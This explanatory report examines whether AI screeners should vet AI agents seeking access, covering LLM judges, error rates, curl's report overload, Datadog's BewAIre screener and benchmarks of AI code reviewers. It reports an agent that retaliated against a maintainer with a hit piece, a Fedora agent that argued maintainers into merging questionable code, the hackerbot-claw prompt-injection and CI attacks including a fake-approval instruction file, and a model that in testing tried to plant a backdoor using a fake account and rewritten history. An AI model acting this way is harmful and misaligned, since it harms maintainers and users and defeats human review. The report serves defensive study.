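# Should AI agents vet other AI agents that seek access or trust?

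## What is being decided when an agent asks for access or trust?

An AI agent is a program built around a large language model (LLM), a system trained to read and write text. With little supervision, it can search the web, write and run code, post messages and, on some systems, spend money. Unfamiliar agents now offer code to software projects, open accounts and sell services in places built for people, and somebody has to decide which of them to let in. An *AI screener* is an AI system that makes that decision or advises on it. The *applicant* is the person, program or combination of the two seeking access. An agent's *principal* is the person or organisation it acts for.

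### Three applicants

In February 2026, an AI agent named MJ Rathbun offered a code change to matplotlib, a Python plotting library with about 130 million downloads a month. Using the account crabby-rathbun on the code-hosting site GitHub, it submitted a *pull request* (a proposed change that a project's maintainers can accept or reject). The change addressed an issue labelled "Good first issue" about a minor possible gain in speed (Willison, 2026). Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request because matplotlib required a human contributor to show that they understood any new code. According to Shambaugh, in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the agent then searched the internet for his personal information and published a post accusing him of prejudice and insecurity.

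The second applicant is more ordinary: a new LinkedIn account with a name, a photograph and a work history. It might belong to a job seeker or to someone who runs hundreds of similar accounts. Besedo's *Fake Accounts Are Getting Way More Common on LinkedIn (Data)* lists the three groups into which LinkedIn sorts the fake accounts it removes: those blocked automatically at registration, those restricted later but before any user complained, and those restricted after a complaint. LinkedIn also employs investigators who look for coordinated abuse, and members can appeal a restriction, according to its *California Terms of Service Report* for the second half of 2024.

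Investigators look for coordination because a fake account seldom has much effect on its own. In a *Sybil attack*, one party creates many identities to gain influence meant for many parties, such as by voting forty times under forty names. *Coordinated inauthentic behaviour* is the broader term for accounts that act together while hiding their connection or who runs them.

The third applicant wants to be hired. Suppose a company's purchasing agent needs a dataset cleaned and finds an unknown agent that will do it for a few dollars. The seller may describe itself in an Agent Card, a file listing its skills and address, but *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that such cards are "fundamentally self-claims". A standard called ERC-8004, which went live on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026, is meant to give the buyer more information. It provides three public registers: one of agents'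 identities, one of ratings by past clients, and one of independent checks on the agents' work.

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, examined every entry up to 13 May 2026 in the first two registers on three blockchains. The third register was not yet in operation. They counted more than 170,000 registered agents, of which only 3% to 15%, depending on the chain, had a valid registration file with at least one address for reaching a service. Among the accounts that had left ratings, they flagged 73.5% on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base for coordinated Sybil behaviour. A buyer who consults those ratings therefore has to judge whether the raters are genuine, much as LinkedIn does with a new account.

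### Four questions inside "trust"

Deciding whether to trust the agent in each of these cases involves four separate questions: who is it, who answers for it, what may it do, and will it behave well? Engineers already treat most of these questions separately. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), covers identification, authentication, authorisation and the tracing of actions back to a human as separate topics. The draft leaves "external agents from untrusted sources" out of the project's first phase, and all three applicants fall into that category.

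*Authentication* establishes only whether the applicant controls the account, key or name it presents. A password or a cryptographic signature can show this. GitHub could confirm that whoever opened the pull request controlled the crabby-rathbun account, but little else. Authentication establishes even less about agents, because anyone can copy a model or a key, and Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) note in *AI Identity* that no cryptographic check can tell the copies apart. A login also doesn't show whether a person or a program is using the account. After the agent's operator came forward, Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack by itself, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that there was no agent, only a human pretending to be one.

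The decision also involves *accountability*. An agent has no legal personhood, so a person or an organisation has to answer for it. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) separates ownership, which ties an agent to the human responsible for it, from delegation, which gives the agent a temporary right to act. In its example, Alice owns an agent and authorises it to trade up to $50,000 between two set times. An outside service can see the link between Alice and her agent only if the agent discloses it. Many agents operate their user's account as though they were the user, and *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends replacing that practice with an access token that names both the user and the agent.

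Matplotlib had no such link to follow. Shambaugh wrote that in theory whoever deploys an agent is responsible for it, but in practice nobody could find out whose computer it was running on. The operator eventually wrote to him anonymously. They said they had supervised the agent with replies of five to ten words, and had neither ordered the post nor read it before it went up. Shambaugh could not check any of this.

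*Authorisation* concerns what the applicant may do, and it comes in degrees. On GitHub, a stranger can propose a change to a public project without being able to merge it. A maintainer may also have to approve the automated jobs triggered by a stranger's pull request before they run (GitHub, *Approving workflow runs from forks*). Since June 2026, maintainers have been able to cap how many pull requests an outsider has open at once, and requests opened by an AI agent count towards its user's cap (GitHub, *Limit open pull requests for users without write access*, 2026). Maintainers can apply all these controls without forming an opinion about the contributor. Agent networks can make similar distinctions. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes SAGA, a system that separates permission to contact an agent from authorisation of each later request.

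The remaining question is *prediction*, or how the agent will behave. Otsuka and colleagues write that an agent with flawless credentials "can still act outside its mandate the moment after authentication completes". Someone may have manipulated it, it may make a mistake, or a new version of the model may behave differently. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026) also raises the possibility that an agent with a verified identity could lie about its abilities.

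An agent's good record is a reason to trust it, but does not settle whether to trust it with a given task. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) defines reputation as an agent's public history of reliability, and trust as the private threshold that somebody sets for a particular task. An agent can build a good reputation by accepting only easy work, so someone still has to judge whether, for example, cleaning twenty small datasets without complaints is a reason to trust it with the payroll.

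Prediction needs judgement of this kind. A lookup or a fixed rule can answer the other three questions, provided people have chosen the rules and the necessary records exist. On social platforms, those records often don't exist. If LinkedIn has no document tying an account to a person, it has to infer who is behind the account from how the account behaves, which also takes judgement. The case for an AI screener is therefore stronger where more of the questions need judgement.

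### How an LLM judge reaches a verdict

The AI screener most often proposed for such judgements is an *LLM judge*, a language model that scores or classifies the output or conduct of others. Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, write its operation as a function:

R = P_θ(X, C)

X is the item or items to be judged. C is the context, which consists of the instructions, the criteria and perhaps a few worked examples. P_θ is the language model with trained parameters θ, and R is the result.

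For a pull request, ordinary software first gathers X, which might be the changed lines of code, the contributor's description of them and the account's history. It puts these in a prompt with C, which might contain the project's contribution rules, a description of what malicious code tends to look like, and the answer format. The model then writes its answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes a sample prompt instructing the model to reason step by step and then give a whole number from 1 to 10. Ordinary software then extracts the number and compares it with a threshold. The model's parameters stay fixed throughout, so a maintainer changes the criteria by editing the instructions.

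Given one item, the judge returns an absolute score or a label. Given two, it picks the better one. This comparison would suit a purchasing agent choosing between sellers. Given a longer list, it ranks the items.

Platforms have long used automated classifiers trained on thousands of examples that developers labelled safe or unsafe. These classifiers learn to imitate the labels without being given the policy behind them, so a new policy requires new training. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two models that take the written policy along with the content and return a conclusion with the reasoning behind it. A review site could write its own rule about fake reviews and apply it the same day. However, OpenAI found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform these models, which are also slow and expensive enough to make checking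 everything on a large platform difficult.

An AI screener can assess only the information that the surrounding software gives it. The agent MJ Rathbun worked from a file of personality instructions that included "Don't stand down", a line that either its operator or the agent itself may have written. Matplotlib's maintainers had no access to that file, and an AI screener in their place wouldn't have had access either. Reviewing the agent's code would not have revealed the problem, because the harm came from what the agent did after the maintainers refused it.

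The model may also fail to separate its instructions from the applicant's own material, because both reach it as text. *Prompt injection* exploits this by placing text in the material an AI reads so that the AI treats it as an instruction. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2026) describes the effect as tricking a model into disregarding its original instructions. A crude version would be a comment in the submitted code, addressed to automated reviewers, claiming that the security team has already approved the code.

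### Blocking, ranking and raising an alarm

A verdict does nothing until someone connects it to an action, and the same judge can do very different work depending on the connection.

A blocking screener acts before the applicant gets anything. LinkedIn's automatic refusals at registration work this way. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes another example, one arrangement for paying agents in which the buyer's money sits in escrow while an "evaluator agent" assesses the delivered work. The protocol then pays the seller or refunds the buyer based on that assessment. If a blocking screener wrongly refuses someone, the refusal takes effect at once, possibly without any person having looked at the case.

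A ranking screener leaves the decision with people but changes the order in which they see things. Researchers who study how to supervise untrusted AI systems have proposed that a monitor give each piece of work a suspicion score and that people audit the highest-scoring work. Wibowo and Polyzos call this approach only partly effective against subtle backdoors, meaning hidden ways into a program. Its effectiveness depends largely on how far down the list people read. If maintainers check only the top twenty items each week, the screener has in effect let through an attack it ranked twenty-first.

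An alarm screener reviews an applicant's conduct after it gets in and calls for action if something looks wrong. OpenAI runs its internal judge this way in some settings, so that users get a quick response and the company can still step in later. It also uses small, fast classifiers to choose which content the slower judge reviews. Late review suits harm that can be undone. LinkedIn can suspend an account on its second day, but a maintainer cannot recall malicious code from computers that have already installed it, and a blockchain payment is generally final.

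### Counting the errors

Three proportions describe how well any of these screeners performs. The counts below are invented: 1,000 applicants, of whom 20 are malicious.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Legitimate | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

The *detection rate* is the share of malicious applicants that the screener flags, here 18 of 20, or 90%. The *false positive rate* is the share of legitimate applicants that it wrongly flags, 49 of 980, or 5%. The *base rate* is the share of all applicants that are malicious, 20 of 1,000, or 2%. It depends on who applies, not on the screener, and because it is so low, 49 of the 67 flags in this example fall on legitimate applicants. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* says that most open-source contributors act in good faith, so a low base rate is a reasonable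 guess for open-source software.

Whoever runs the screener can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. Lowering the threshold for flagging catches more of the 20 but also wrongly flags more of the 980. A screener that flags every agent has a detection rate of 100%, so a detection rate means very little without the false positive rate.

To fill in such a table, someone must also decide afterwards which applicants were malicious, and the crabby-rathbun case shows that this can be difficult. A tester judging the code would probably put the agent's pull request in the second row, but one judging its conduct over the following days would have good reason to put it in the first.

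## Are human gatekeepers really being outrun?

The usual argument for AI screeners is that agents can produce work faster than people can check it, so human reviewers will keep falling behind unless a machine helps them. GitHub observes that a pull request now takes seconds to generate, while reviewing one takes as much work as before. Maintainers' figures mostly support this. But at curl, which has published the most detailed numbers, most of the reports now overwhelming the team are good, and a screener would have to let those through.

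### How many reports fill a week

If a report takes *s* hours to review and a team has *C* hours a week, the team can clear *C/s* reports a week. Any reports beyond that join a backlog, which grows every week until fewer reports arrive or the team gets more hours. Christopher Robinson, chief technology officer of the Open Source Security Foundation, put *s* at two to eight unbudgeted hours in Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*.

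A team of five volunteers who can each spare three hours a week would have 15 hours, enough for seven two-hour reports, or for one eight-hour report and most of a second. Robinson estimated that a popular project used to receive two or three reports a week, and a less popular one about one a month. Three eight-hour reports would take 24 hours, so a team like this could already have been short of time before agents arrived.

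Robinson says some projects now get hundreds of reports at once. Handling two hundred would take 400 to 1,600 hours, or six months to two years of this team's time. One person with an agent could generate that many in an hour and forty minutes, at thirty seconds each.

Robinson's range is an estimate. A reviewer can reject an obviously bogus report in much less than two hours, but plausible ones take longer. Robinson also said that many submitters can no longer answer follow-up questions about what they sent, so the maintainer has to do all the checking.

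### What happened at curl

Curl, a program and code library for transferring data, has perhaps thirty billion installations. In July 2025, its founder, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025) that each security report occupied three or four of the security team's seven members for half an hour to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 person-hours in total. About two reports were arriving each week, though the latest week had brought eight. Only about 5% of that year's submissions had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities, so the team was reading about twenty reports, and working 30 to 240 person-hours, for every real one. Stenberg works on curl full time, but some colleagues might have only three hours a week for it, and a single bad report could use up all three.

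Curl had been paying for vulnerabilities since 2019, over $90,000 for 81 genuine ones, and the money attracted people who hoped to use AI to find some to sell. Stenberg tried other remedies before he stopped paying. LWN, a Linux news site, reported from one of his talks that curl had added a form asking reporters whether they had used AI. That worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. Anyone he banned could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped a little. In his weekly note of 20 December 2025, Stenberg counted twelve submissions in a week through the reporting platform HackerOne, none of them confirmed. The reward programme ended on 31 January 2026.

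Then the reports got better. In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg (2026) wrote that 15% to 16% of reports were being confirmed, a rate at least as high as before AI-written reports became common, even though the volume was about double that of 2025. Almost every report involved AI. In an informal poll, people from more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told him they were seeing the same thing. Curl had stopped paying for reports just before the change, but because so many other projects saw it too, better tools probably explain more of it than the end of payments does.

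The improvement did not reduce the team's workload. By May 2026 curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. In *The pressure*, Stenberg (2026) wrote that he was spending nearly all his days on them and that his wife had raised concerns about his hours for the first time. The project already had a record twelve confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for its next release, with half the release cycle still to go.

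Curl then stopped accepting vulnerability reports throughout July. Stenberg (2026) called this possibly the project's best decision in a long while. The maintainers rested and went back to reviewing features, no paying customer complained, and no emergency arose. Stenberg could not yet rule out that attackers had gained from the delay. The October release fixed 22 vulnerabilities, including the first that curl had rated high-severity since 2023. An Anthropic employee had found that one with the company's AI scanner, and the team confirmed it within hours of the report.

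In autumn 2026 Stenberg wrote that the junk had been "practically gone" since spring and that the project now had a much harder problem, a high volume of good reports. His post *curl on OSS-Scanner* gives the example of 45 claimed vulnerabilities that Anthropic's scanner sent curl in a single email on 5 November. The maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and the remaining one was so wrong that following its advice would have created the vulnerability it warned about. The team reached a first verdict on all 45 within days. Eleven of the bugs still needed fixing when Stenberg wrote the post.

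Even a perfect screener, told to discard only worthless reports, would have removed just four of curl's 45. Of the reports curl received earlier in 2026, about 43% described an ordinary bug and roughly 15% a real vulnerability, so perfect screening might have removed two in five. In 2025, when 5% of reports were genuine, it could have removed far more. After screening, somebody still has to write the patch, work out when the flaw first appeared, and draft the public advisory.

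A screener could also sort vulnerabilities from ordinary bugs, which can wait. But Stenberg notes that AI reports keep confusing the two, as do human reporters. An earlier scan with Anthropic's Mythos model listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, and the curl team agreed with one.

In the post *A human in control*, Stenberg (2026) wrote that AI reviewers often find another problem in a complicated change after the human reviewers have no more objections. People catch other problems and keep changes consistent with the project's design, so they still decide what goes into curl.

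Curl is only one project, and it is unusual in having a full-time lead and paying customers. A library with one volunteer might never get through a batch of 45. James Ranson, who maintains a smaller project called Trickster, told Axios that maintainers like him were "just praying" not to be the next target.

### When the applicant is an agent

In most of the curl cases, a person used AI and then submitted the result. In two incidents in 2026, an agent also seems to have submitted the result itself, and both incidents took up maintainers' time that isn't counted in the queue calculation.

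The first is the matplotlib case. Shambaugh could turn down MJ Rathbun's code without much review, because the project's policy settled the matter. He had already spent longer describing and benchmarking the problem than it would have taken him to fix it, because the task was meant to teach a newcomer how to contribute. That effort is wasted on an agent. (The maintainers later decided that the speed gain was too fragile to be worth merging from anyone.)

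Most of the harm came after the refusal, and a faster reviewer would not have prevented any of it. The agent's code submission, its attack on Shambaugh and its later apology all fell within one continuous 59-hour stretch. Shambaugh estimated that a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, mostly where people had linked directly to its post. The operator had told the agent to find projects, open pull requests and answer comments on its own schedule, and left it running for six days after the attack, according to Shambaugh.

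The second incident took place at Fedora, a Linux distribution, in late May 2026. LWN's report, *AI agent runs amok in Fedora and elsewhere* (2026), describes an agent that reassigned bugs, made up unhelpful replies to bug reports and persuaded maintainers to merge questionable code into Anaconda, Fedora's installer. It also sent pull requests to several outside projects, some of which accepted them. The agent used the account of an established contributor, Nathan Giovannini.

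On 27 May, Adam Williamson of Fedora's quality team warned Fedora's mailing lists about the agent. He assumed that Giovannini was running it, and suggested that it stop assigning bugs to him, changing their status or posting confident advice unless a knowledgeable person had checked its work. Later that day, in a thread to which Giovannini (2026) also contributed, Williamson passed on Giovannini's reply that someone had compromised his credentials and that he was not behind the agent. Williamson said he would now review everything the account had done even more aggressively, and asked others to help.

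By then the code had reached users. According to The Context's *An AI Agent Ran Amok in Fedora*, a secondary account that draws on LWN's reporting, the patches shipped in Anaconda 45.5 on 26 May, and the developers removed them in version 45.6 on 2 June. The account had been active in Fedora's bug tracker since 2016. When maintainers objected to a patch, the agent replied with more generated arguments until they gave in. Williamson saw nothing outright malicious in its actions.

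Neither incident shows an agent building a good record to abuse it later. Rathbun's operator called the project a social experiment, and whoever ran the Fedora agent seems to have taken over a history that a person had built. But an agent that gets a few harmless changes accepted acquires a track record whether or not anyone planned it. Martin Kolman, who works on Anaconda, compared the episode with the XZ backdoor, in which a contributor to a widely used compression tool spent close to two years earning trust before planting malicious code. He pointed out that in its early stages such an attack looks just like the work of a helpful newcomer. A person can keep that up in only a few projects, but The Context argues that an agent could do it in dozens at once.

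### Responses that need no AI judgement

Projects have found several ways to reduce the load without using AI to judge submissions. The bluntest is to refuse contributions from outsiders. Since February 2026, GitHub has let maintainers restrict pull requests to existing collaborators or turn them off, and maintainers can also temporarily limit activity by certain users. The terminal program Ghostty has moved to invitations, and Vouch, an experimental system, requires a trusted maintainer to vouch for each newcomer. The database SQLite accepts bug reports from anyone but does not accept code from outsiders. GitHub acknowledges that restrictions like these can fall hardest on first-time contributors acting in good faith. A project that closes to outsiders also gives up its way of finding future maintainers, which is the purpose of matplotlib's beginner tasks.

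Rate limits are gentler. The preprint server arXiv introduced a submission cap in October 2026, and GitHub's limit on open pull requests works similarly. A cap applies regardless of quality, so it restricts a prolific expert as much as a careless beginner. It also applies per account, and accounts are easy to create. If a project allows each outsider two open requests, someone with a hundred accounts can still open two hundred.

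AutoGPT, an open-source agent project, accepts outside code but makes contributors do more of the checking. In GitHub's *Your contributors are AI-first now. Is your project?*, AutoGPT's founding AI engineer, Nicholas Tindle, describes the rules. A pull request must follow the project's template, and tests must cover 80% of the backend code. The contributor must also sign a licence agreement through a web browser, or the project closes the request after a week. The team threatened to close badly formatted requests automatically, but agents followed the template before it had to. The team now almost never receives broken code, but somebody still has to read and reject working code that doesn't fit its plans.

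These rules also take effort to maintain. AutoGPT is on its third version of the instructions it writes for visiting agents, and Tindle found that bad instructions were worse than none. The licence agreement involves a human only because agents are still bad at that kind of browser login, and they may get better at it.

Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in public, so that anyone can help assess and fix them. Stenberg does not expect this to reduce the work per report, only to spread it over more people. It also gives attackers slightly more time to study each flaw before the fix ships. Curl has also raised its bar for calling something a vulnerability. Stenberg had earlier considered charging a refundable fee for each report, but he thought it hostile for an open project, and neither curl nor HackerOne had a way to collect it.

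### Poor work and deliberate attack

Nearly all of these measures make submitting less rewarding or more trouble. That works well against careless submissions, because the people behind them want quick money or credit and will often improve the work or give up. The harm also shrinks with the volume, so a project that receives half as many bad reports loses about half as many hours.

An attacker trying to plant a backdoor will put up with much more. They can follow the template, write the tests, sign the agreement and stay under the cap, and they need to succeed only once. Suppose reviewers catch 95% of malicious changes, each review is independent, and an attacker tries twenty projects. The chance that at least one change gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. With ten projects, it is still about 40%.

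Many of the controls would have missed the Fedora agent. A ban on outsiders doesn't stop an account that already has access, and a rule against AI contributions works only if somebody notices the AI. Better login security might have kept the agent out, if Giovannini's explanation is right. Narrower permissions would at least have stopped it from reassigning other people's bugs. Fedora responded by revoking the account's group privileges.

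Overload makes an attack easier, because a tired maintainer with a long queue has more reason to accept a plausible answer and move on. Clearing out junk therefore helps with security too, but it is a much easier task for a screener than stopping an attack. If a screener wrongly rejects a decent bug report, the reporter can usually send it again. To stop the Anaconda patches, a screener would have had to object to plausible code from an account with ten years of history, and keep objecting however many times the agent argued back.

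## How well do AI screeners catch malicious code contributions?

The most detailed public account of an AI screener for pull requests comes from Datadog, a monitoring and security software company. Datadog built the screener, BewAIre, to protect its own code and now sells it as part of a code-scanning product. Nearly all the published figures on BewAIre come from Datadog. Independent researchers have tested other AI reviewers on subtler attacks, and most caught far fewer than Datadog reports for BewAIre.

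### How BewAIre reviews a pull request

Datadog handles nearly 10,000 pull requests a week across its internal and public repositories. In *Detecting malicious pull requests at scale with LLMs*, Lamb, Hamsen and colleagues describe how the first version of BewAIre screened them. It collected each pull request from GitHub, extracted the changed lines, and added context such as the author and the type of repository. A language model then classified the change as benign or malicious and gave its reasons. If the verdict was malicious, Datadog's security engineers received an alert.

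The model did worse on very large changes, which attackers use to hide a few malicious lines among thousands of harmless ones. BewAIre therefore repeatedly splits a large change in two until the pieces are small enough, cutting at the start of a new file if possible and otherwise at the end of a line. The model classifies each piece separately, and if it flags any piece as malicious, BewAIre treats the whole pull request as malicious.

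*From single pull requests to full software packages*, by Doutre, Peronnet and colleagues, describes a later version that works in two stages. A cheap model reads every change and decides only whether anything looks suspicious. If nothing does, the review ends. Otherwise, a stronger model uses GitHub's records to examine earlier commits, the author's history and any outside packages the change would add. It can check, for example, whether the author reversed a suspicious commit so that it no longer shows in the final version.

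On 690 test changes, the second stage cut false alarms from 17 to none and raised accuracy from 97.4% to 99.86%. That is a drop from 18 errors to one, and the remaining error must have been a missed attack. The second stage reviews only the changes that the first stage flags, so it can clear false alarms but can't catch attacks that the first stage missed. Datadog therefore had to make the first model flag changes more readily. That model also tended to accept web addresses imitating Datadog's own, so ordinary software now checks addresses against a list of likely imitations beforehand.

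Datadog's incident response team still reviews each alert and decides whether to treat it as an incident. Before relying on the system, the company ran it in the background for several months while security staff marked every alert as true or false. Engineers used those marks to revise the model's instructions, and Datadog's in-house attack testers tried to fool the system.

### What three false alarms a week can hide

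Early prototypes had a false positive rate of over 10%, which at Datadog's volume would mean about 1,000 false alarms a week. Over six months, the engineers cut the rate to 0.03%, or about three false alarms a week, mainly by describing known false alarms in the model's instructions, excluding patterns they knew to be safe, and labelling more examples. Lamb and colleagues also report accuracy above 99.3% and balanced accuracy above 93.5% on a test set of "hundreds" of pull requests.

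A test set of that size cannot establish a false positive rate of 0.03%. With 500 legitimate changes, a single false alarm would make the rate 0.2%. Even with none, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.6%, or 60 false alarms a week. The months of background running could support the 0.03% figure, because they would have covered over 100,000 changes and staff checked every alert. But Lamb and colleagues list the rate among the test-set results and do not explain how they measured it.

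Background running reveals much less about missed attacks, since staff checked the alerts and not the thousands of changes that raised none. For the detection rate we have to go back to the test set. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of legitimate changes that the screener correctly passes:

balanced accuracy = (detection rate + (1 − false positive rate)) / 2

BewAIre's balanced accuracy of 93.5% and false positive rate of 0.03% imply that it detected about 87% of malicious changes. This figure is rough and may rest on a few dozen attacks at most, since the overall accuracy suggests that only about one in twenty test changes was malicious. Datadog also says that BewAIre caught every malicious commit in a separate collection of known attacks on npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages.

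Taking 87% and 0.03% at face value, a week of 10,000 pull requests would look like this:

| Malicious requests in the week | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.13 | 3 | 22% |
| 10 | 8.7 | 1.3 | 3 | 74% |
| 100 | 87 | 13 | 3 | 97% |

With one attack a week, most alarms are false, but there are only about four, which a security team can easily check. In the early prototype, the same attack would have been mixed in with 1,000 false alarms. With 100 attacks a week, nearly every alarm would be real, and the team might well conclude that the screener was working better than ever, although 13 attacks had got through, because the share of alarms that are real doesn't measure how many attacks the screener misses.

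Datadog does not say how many real attacks it receives, and the number can change suddenly. In November 2026, attackers used 4,837 hijacked GitHub accounts to open pull requests across 61,764 repositories, according to TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories targeted in widespread attack*. Their program for stealing passwords and keys ran in at least 1,806 of those repositories, according to The Hacker News's *Attacker Used 4,837 Hijacked GitHub Accounts to Run a CI Secret Stealer* (2026). Hijacked accounts can also weaken BewAIre's second stage, because an author's history is less useful when someone else is using the account.

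### The hackerbot-claw attacks

In late February 2026, a GitHub account named hackerbot-claw began attacking public projects. It described itself as an autonomous security research agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. *hackerbot-claw* (Sharma, 2026) lists seven targets: a Microsoft project, Datadog's datadog-iac-scanner, the security scanner Trivy, the Python interpreter RustPython, the popular reference list awesome-go, and two smaller projects, Akri and ambient-code. Sharma co-founded StepSecurity, which sells protection against this kind of attack.

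The agent did not need anyone to accept its code. Many projects run automated jobs, such as formatting checks, when somebody opens a pull request or posts a comment. At several of the targets, these jobs had the project's own permissions while handling material a stranger controlled. Hackerbot-claw looked for jobs that would execute some of that material. At awesome-go it tried six times in 18 hours, and the last two attempts worked.

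Sources disagree about how many projects the agent breached. Sharma's page gives "at least 4", five and "at least 6" in different places. InfoQ's *AI-Powered Bot Compromises GitHub Actions Workflows Across Microsoft, DataDog, and CNCF Projects* gives five. Cohen (2026), in *Hackerbot-Claw*, confirms that the agent's code ran at three projects: Trivy, awesome-go and Akri. Datadog later confirmed that the code had run there too, which makes four. Whether the others count depends on the definition of a breach. At Microsoft's project, the main evidence is that a step that should take milliseconds took more than two and a half minutes. At RustPython, the agent's command started but failed.

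Trivy suffered the most. The agent stole an access token from the project, and 19 minutes later somebody used it to write directly to the repository. The attacker then made the repository private, deleted years of releases and published a suspicious file for Trivy's code-editor extension.

Datadog's experience is the best test of BewAIre against a live attacker. Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper, in *When an AI agent came knocking*, give this sequence for 27 February:

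| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 05:26:25 | Hackerbot-claw opens a pull request |
| 05:26:42 | Its command runs in an automated job but fails |
| 05:26:58 | BewAIre alerts the security team |
| 05:44:30 | Hackerbot-claw opens a second pull request |
| 05:44:45 | Its command runs again, this time successfully |
| 05:46:45 | The agent adds a commit to the repository |
| 16:28:00 | Datadog merges a fix for the vulnerable job |

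BewAIre reached the right verdict in 33 seconds, but the command had run 16 seconds before that. Datadog was lucky that the command failed. BewAIre also flagged the second pull request, but that attack worked because the vulnerable job was still active 18 minutes after the first alert. Using the screener to block merges wouldn't have helped, because the job ran before anyone had considered merging the code. The job itself would have had to wait for the screener's verdict.

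Limited permissions contained the damage. The job could write to the repository, but company-wide rules kept it from changing the main branch or release tags and from approving pull requests. It had no access to critical secrets. The agent managed to add one harmless commit on a new branch.

Hackerbot-claw also targeted AI systems. At ambient-code, it replaced a file of project instructions that Claude reads before reviewing code with instructions to alter a file, commit the change and post a fake approval. Claude refused and warned the maintainers, and did so again when the agent tried a subtler version. At Datadog, where Claude was sorting incoming bug reports, the agent planted instructions for Claude in two of them. Claude ignored the instructions and sorted the reports as usual.

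Claude refused all four attempts, which is encouraging, but they all came from one rather crude attacker. Hamsen and colleagues cite a test in which an attacker with 100 tries had a 21.7% chance of getting an instruction past the newer Claude Opus 4.6. Sharma calls Claude's refusal the only defence that held, but this overlooks Datadog's permission rules, which also helped. Permissions helped at ambient-code too, where Claude had no tools for committing changes, though it could have posted the fake approval.

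### Attacks that look like ordinary code

Hackerbot-claw was easy to recognise because its account was seven days old and had no followers, as BewAIre's second stage noted, and its pull request contained a disguised command with no innocent purpose. A more patient agent would be harder to spot. In testing, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 spent 34 hours trying to plant a backdoor in an open-source project, The Hacker News reported in *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026). When challenged, the model used a fake second account and rewrote the project's record of past changes.

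In *PRWeaver*, Wang, Cheng and Xie (2026) tested AI reviewers on 208 less obvious attacks that they built for ten real projects, most written in Python. Each attack had to leave the project passing its relevant tests and came with a working exploit to prove that it did harm. They ran three general code-review tools, each with two models. When the whole attack came in one pull request, detection rates ranged from 42% for OpenCodeReview with DeepSeek V4 Flash to 79% for Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the three tools caught 56%, 61% and 67%, so the software around the model also matters.

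In one case, a reviewer accurately described two dangerous changes to a login system but mistook them for a deliberate trade-off between security and convenience. A program that sends passwords to a stranger's server is much harder to misinterpret in that way. This difference probably explains much of the gap between these results and Datadog's, although Datadog's test set also included some subtle attacks.

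Even if a screener catches 79% of attacks, an attacker who tries ten projects has about a 91% chance of getting at least one attack through, assuming the reviews are independent.

*SEVRA-BENCH* (Melo, Fogliato and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI reviewers on 1,062 pull requests that reversed real security fixes to bring back known vulnerabilities. The pull requests had misleading descriptions, and the reviewers had to approve or reject them without being told to look for security problems in particular. The strongest reviewers, running on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, rejected most of the requests. Some weaker ones rejected fewer than 40% in some conditions.

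The reviewers did not always identify the security risk in the code they rejected. For vulnerabilities in which a program keeps using memory it has already released, Claude Opus 4.7 gave a security reason for rejection in only 30% of cases and GPT-5.5 in 20%. They often described the programming error without explaining how an attacker could use it. Such a rejection still blocks the change, but the explanation could mislead a maintainer who uses it to decide how suspicious to be of the contributor.

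Melo and colleagues deliberately made their test hard by starting with 2,250 pull requests and keeping only those that at least one of two cheaper models had approved. Those two models were also among the eight tested, so these two scored lower than they would have on the full set.

Neither test measured false alarms, so we can't combine these detection rates with the table above to work out how many alarms would be real. Stronger models generally did better in both tests, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger ones, so current screeners probably catch more malicious code.

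### Packages and agent skills

Package registries face the same problem with whole programs. Anyone can publish on npm or PyPI, its Python equivalent, and other software may install a new version within minutes. Datadog now uses BewAIre to check both registries every ten minutes for new versions of packages that it or its customers use. A whole package is often too long for the second-stage model to read, so the model gets a map of the files and selects which to open. The median package costs an estimated 2.5 cents to check.

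Doutre and colleagues report a detection rate of 95.5% on confirmed malicious packages. They call the false positive rate low but don't give a number. In May 2026, BewAIre detected a malicious version of the npm package node-ipc within five minutes of its release, and Datadog alerted customers in under 50 minutes.

Language models may add less than Datadog's account suggests. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026) compares detectors using F1, a score that combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct. The best combination of detectors included a language model and scored 97.02%, while the best combination without one scored 95.15%. To keep costs down, the study suggests running a cheap scanner on every package and the language model only on those it flags, much like BewAIre's two stages.

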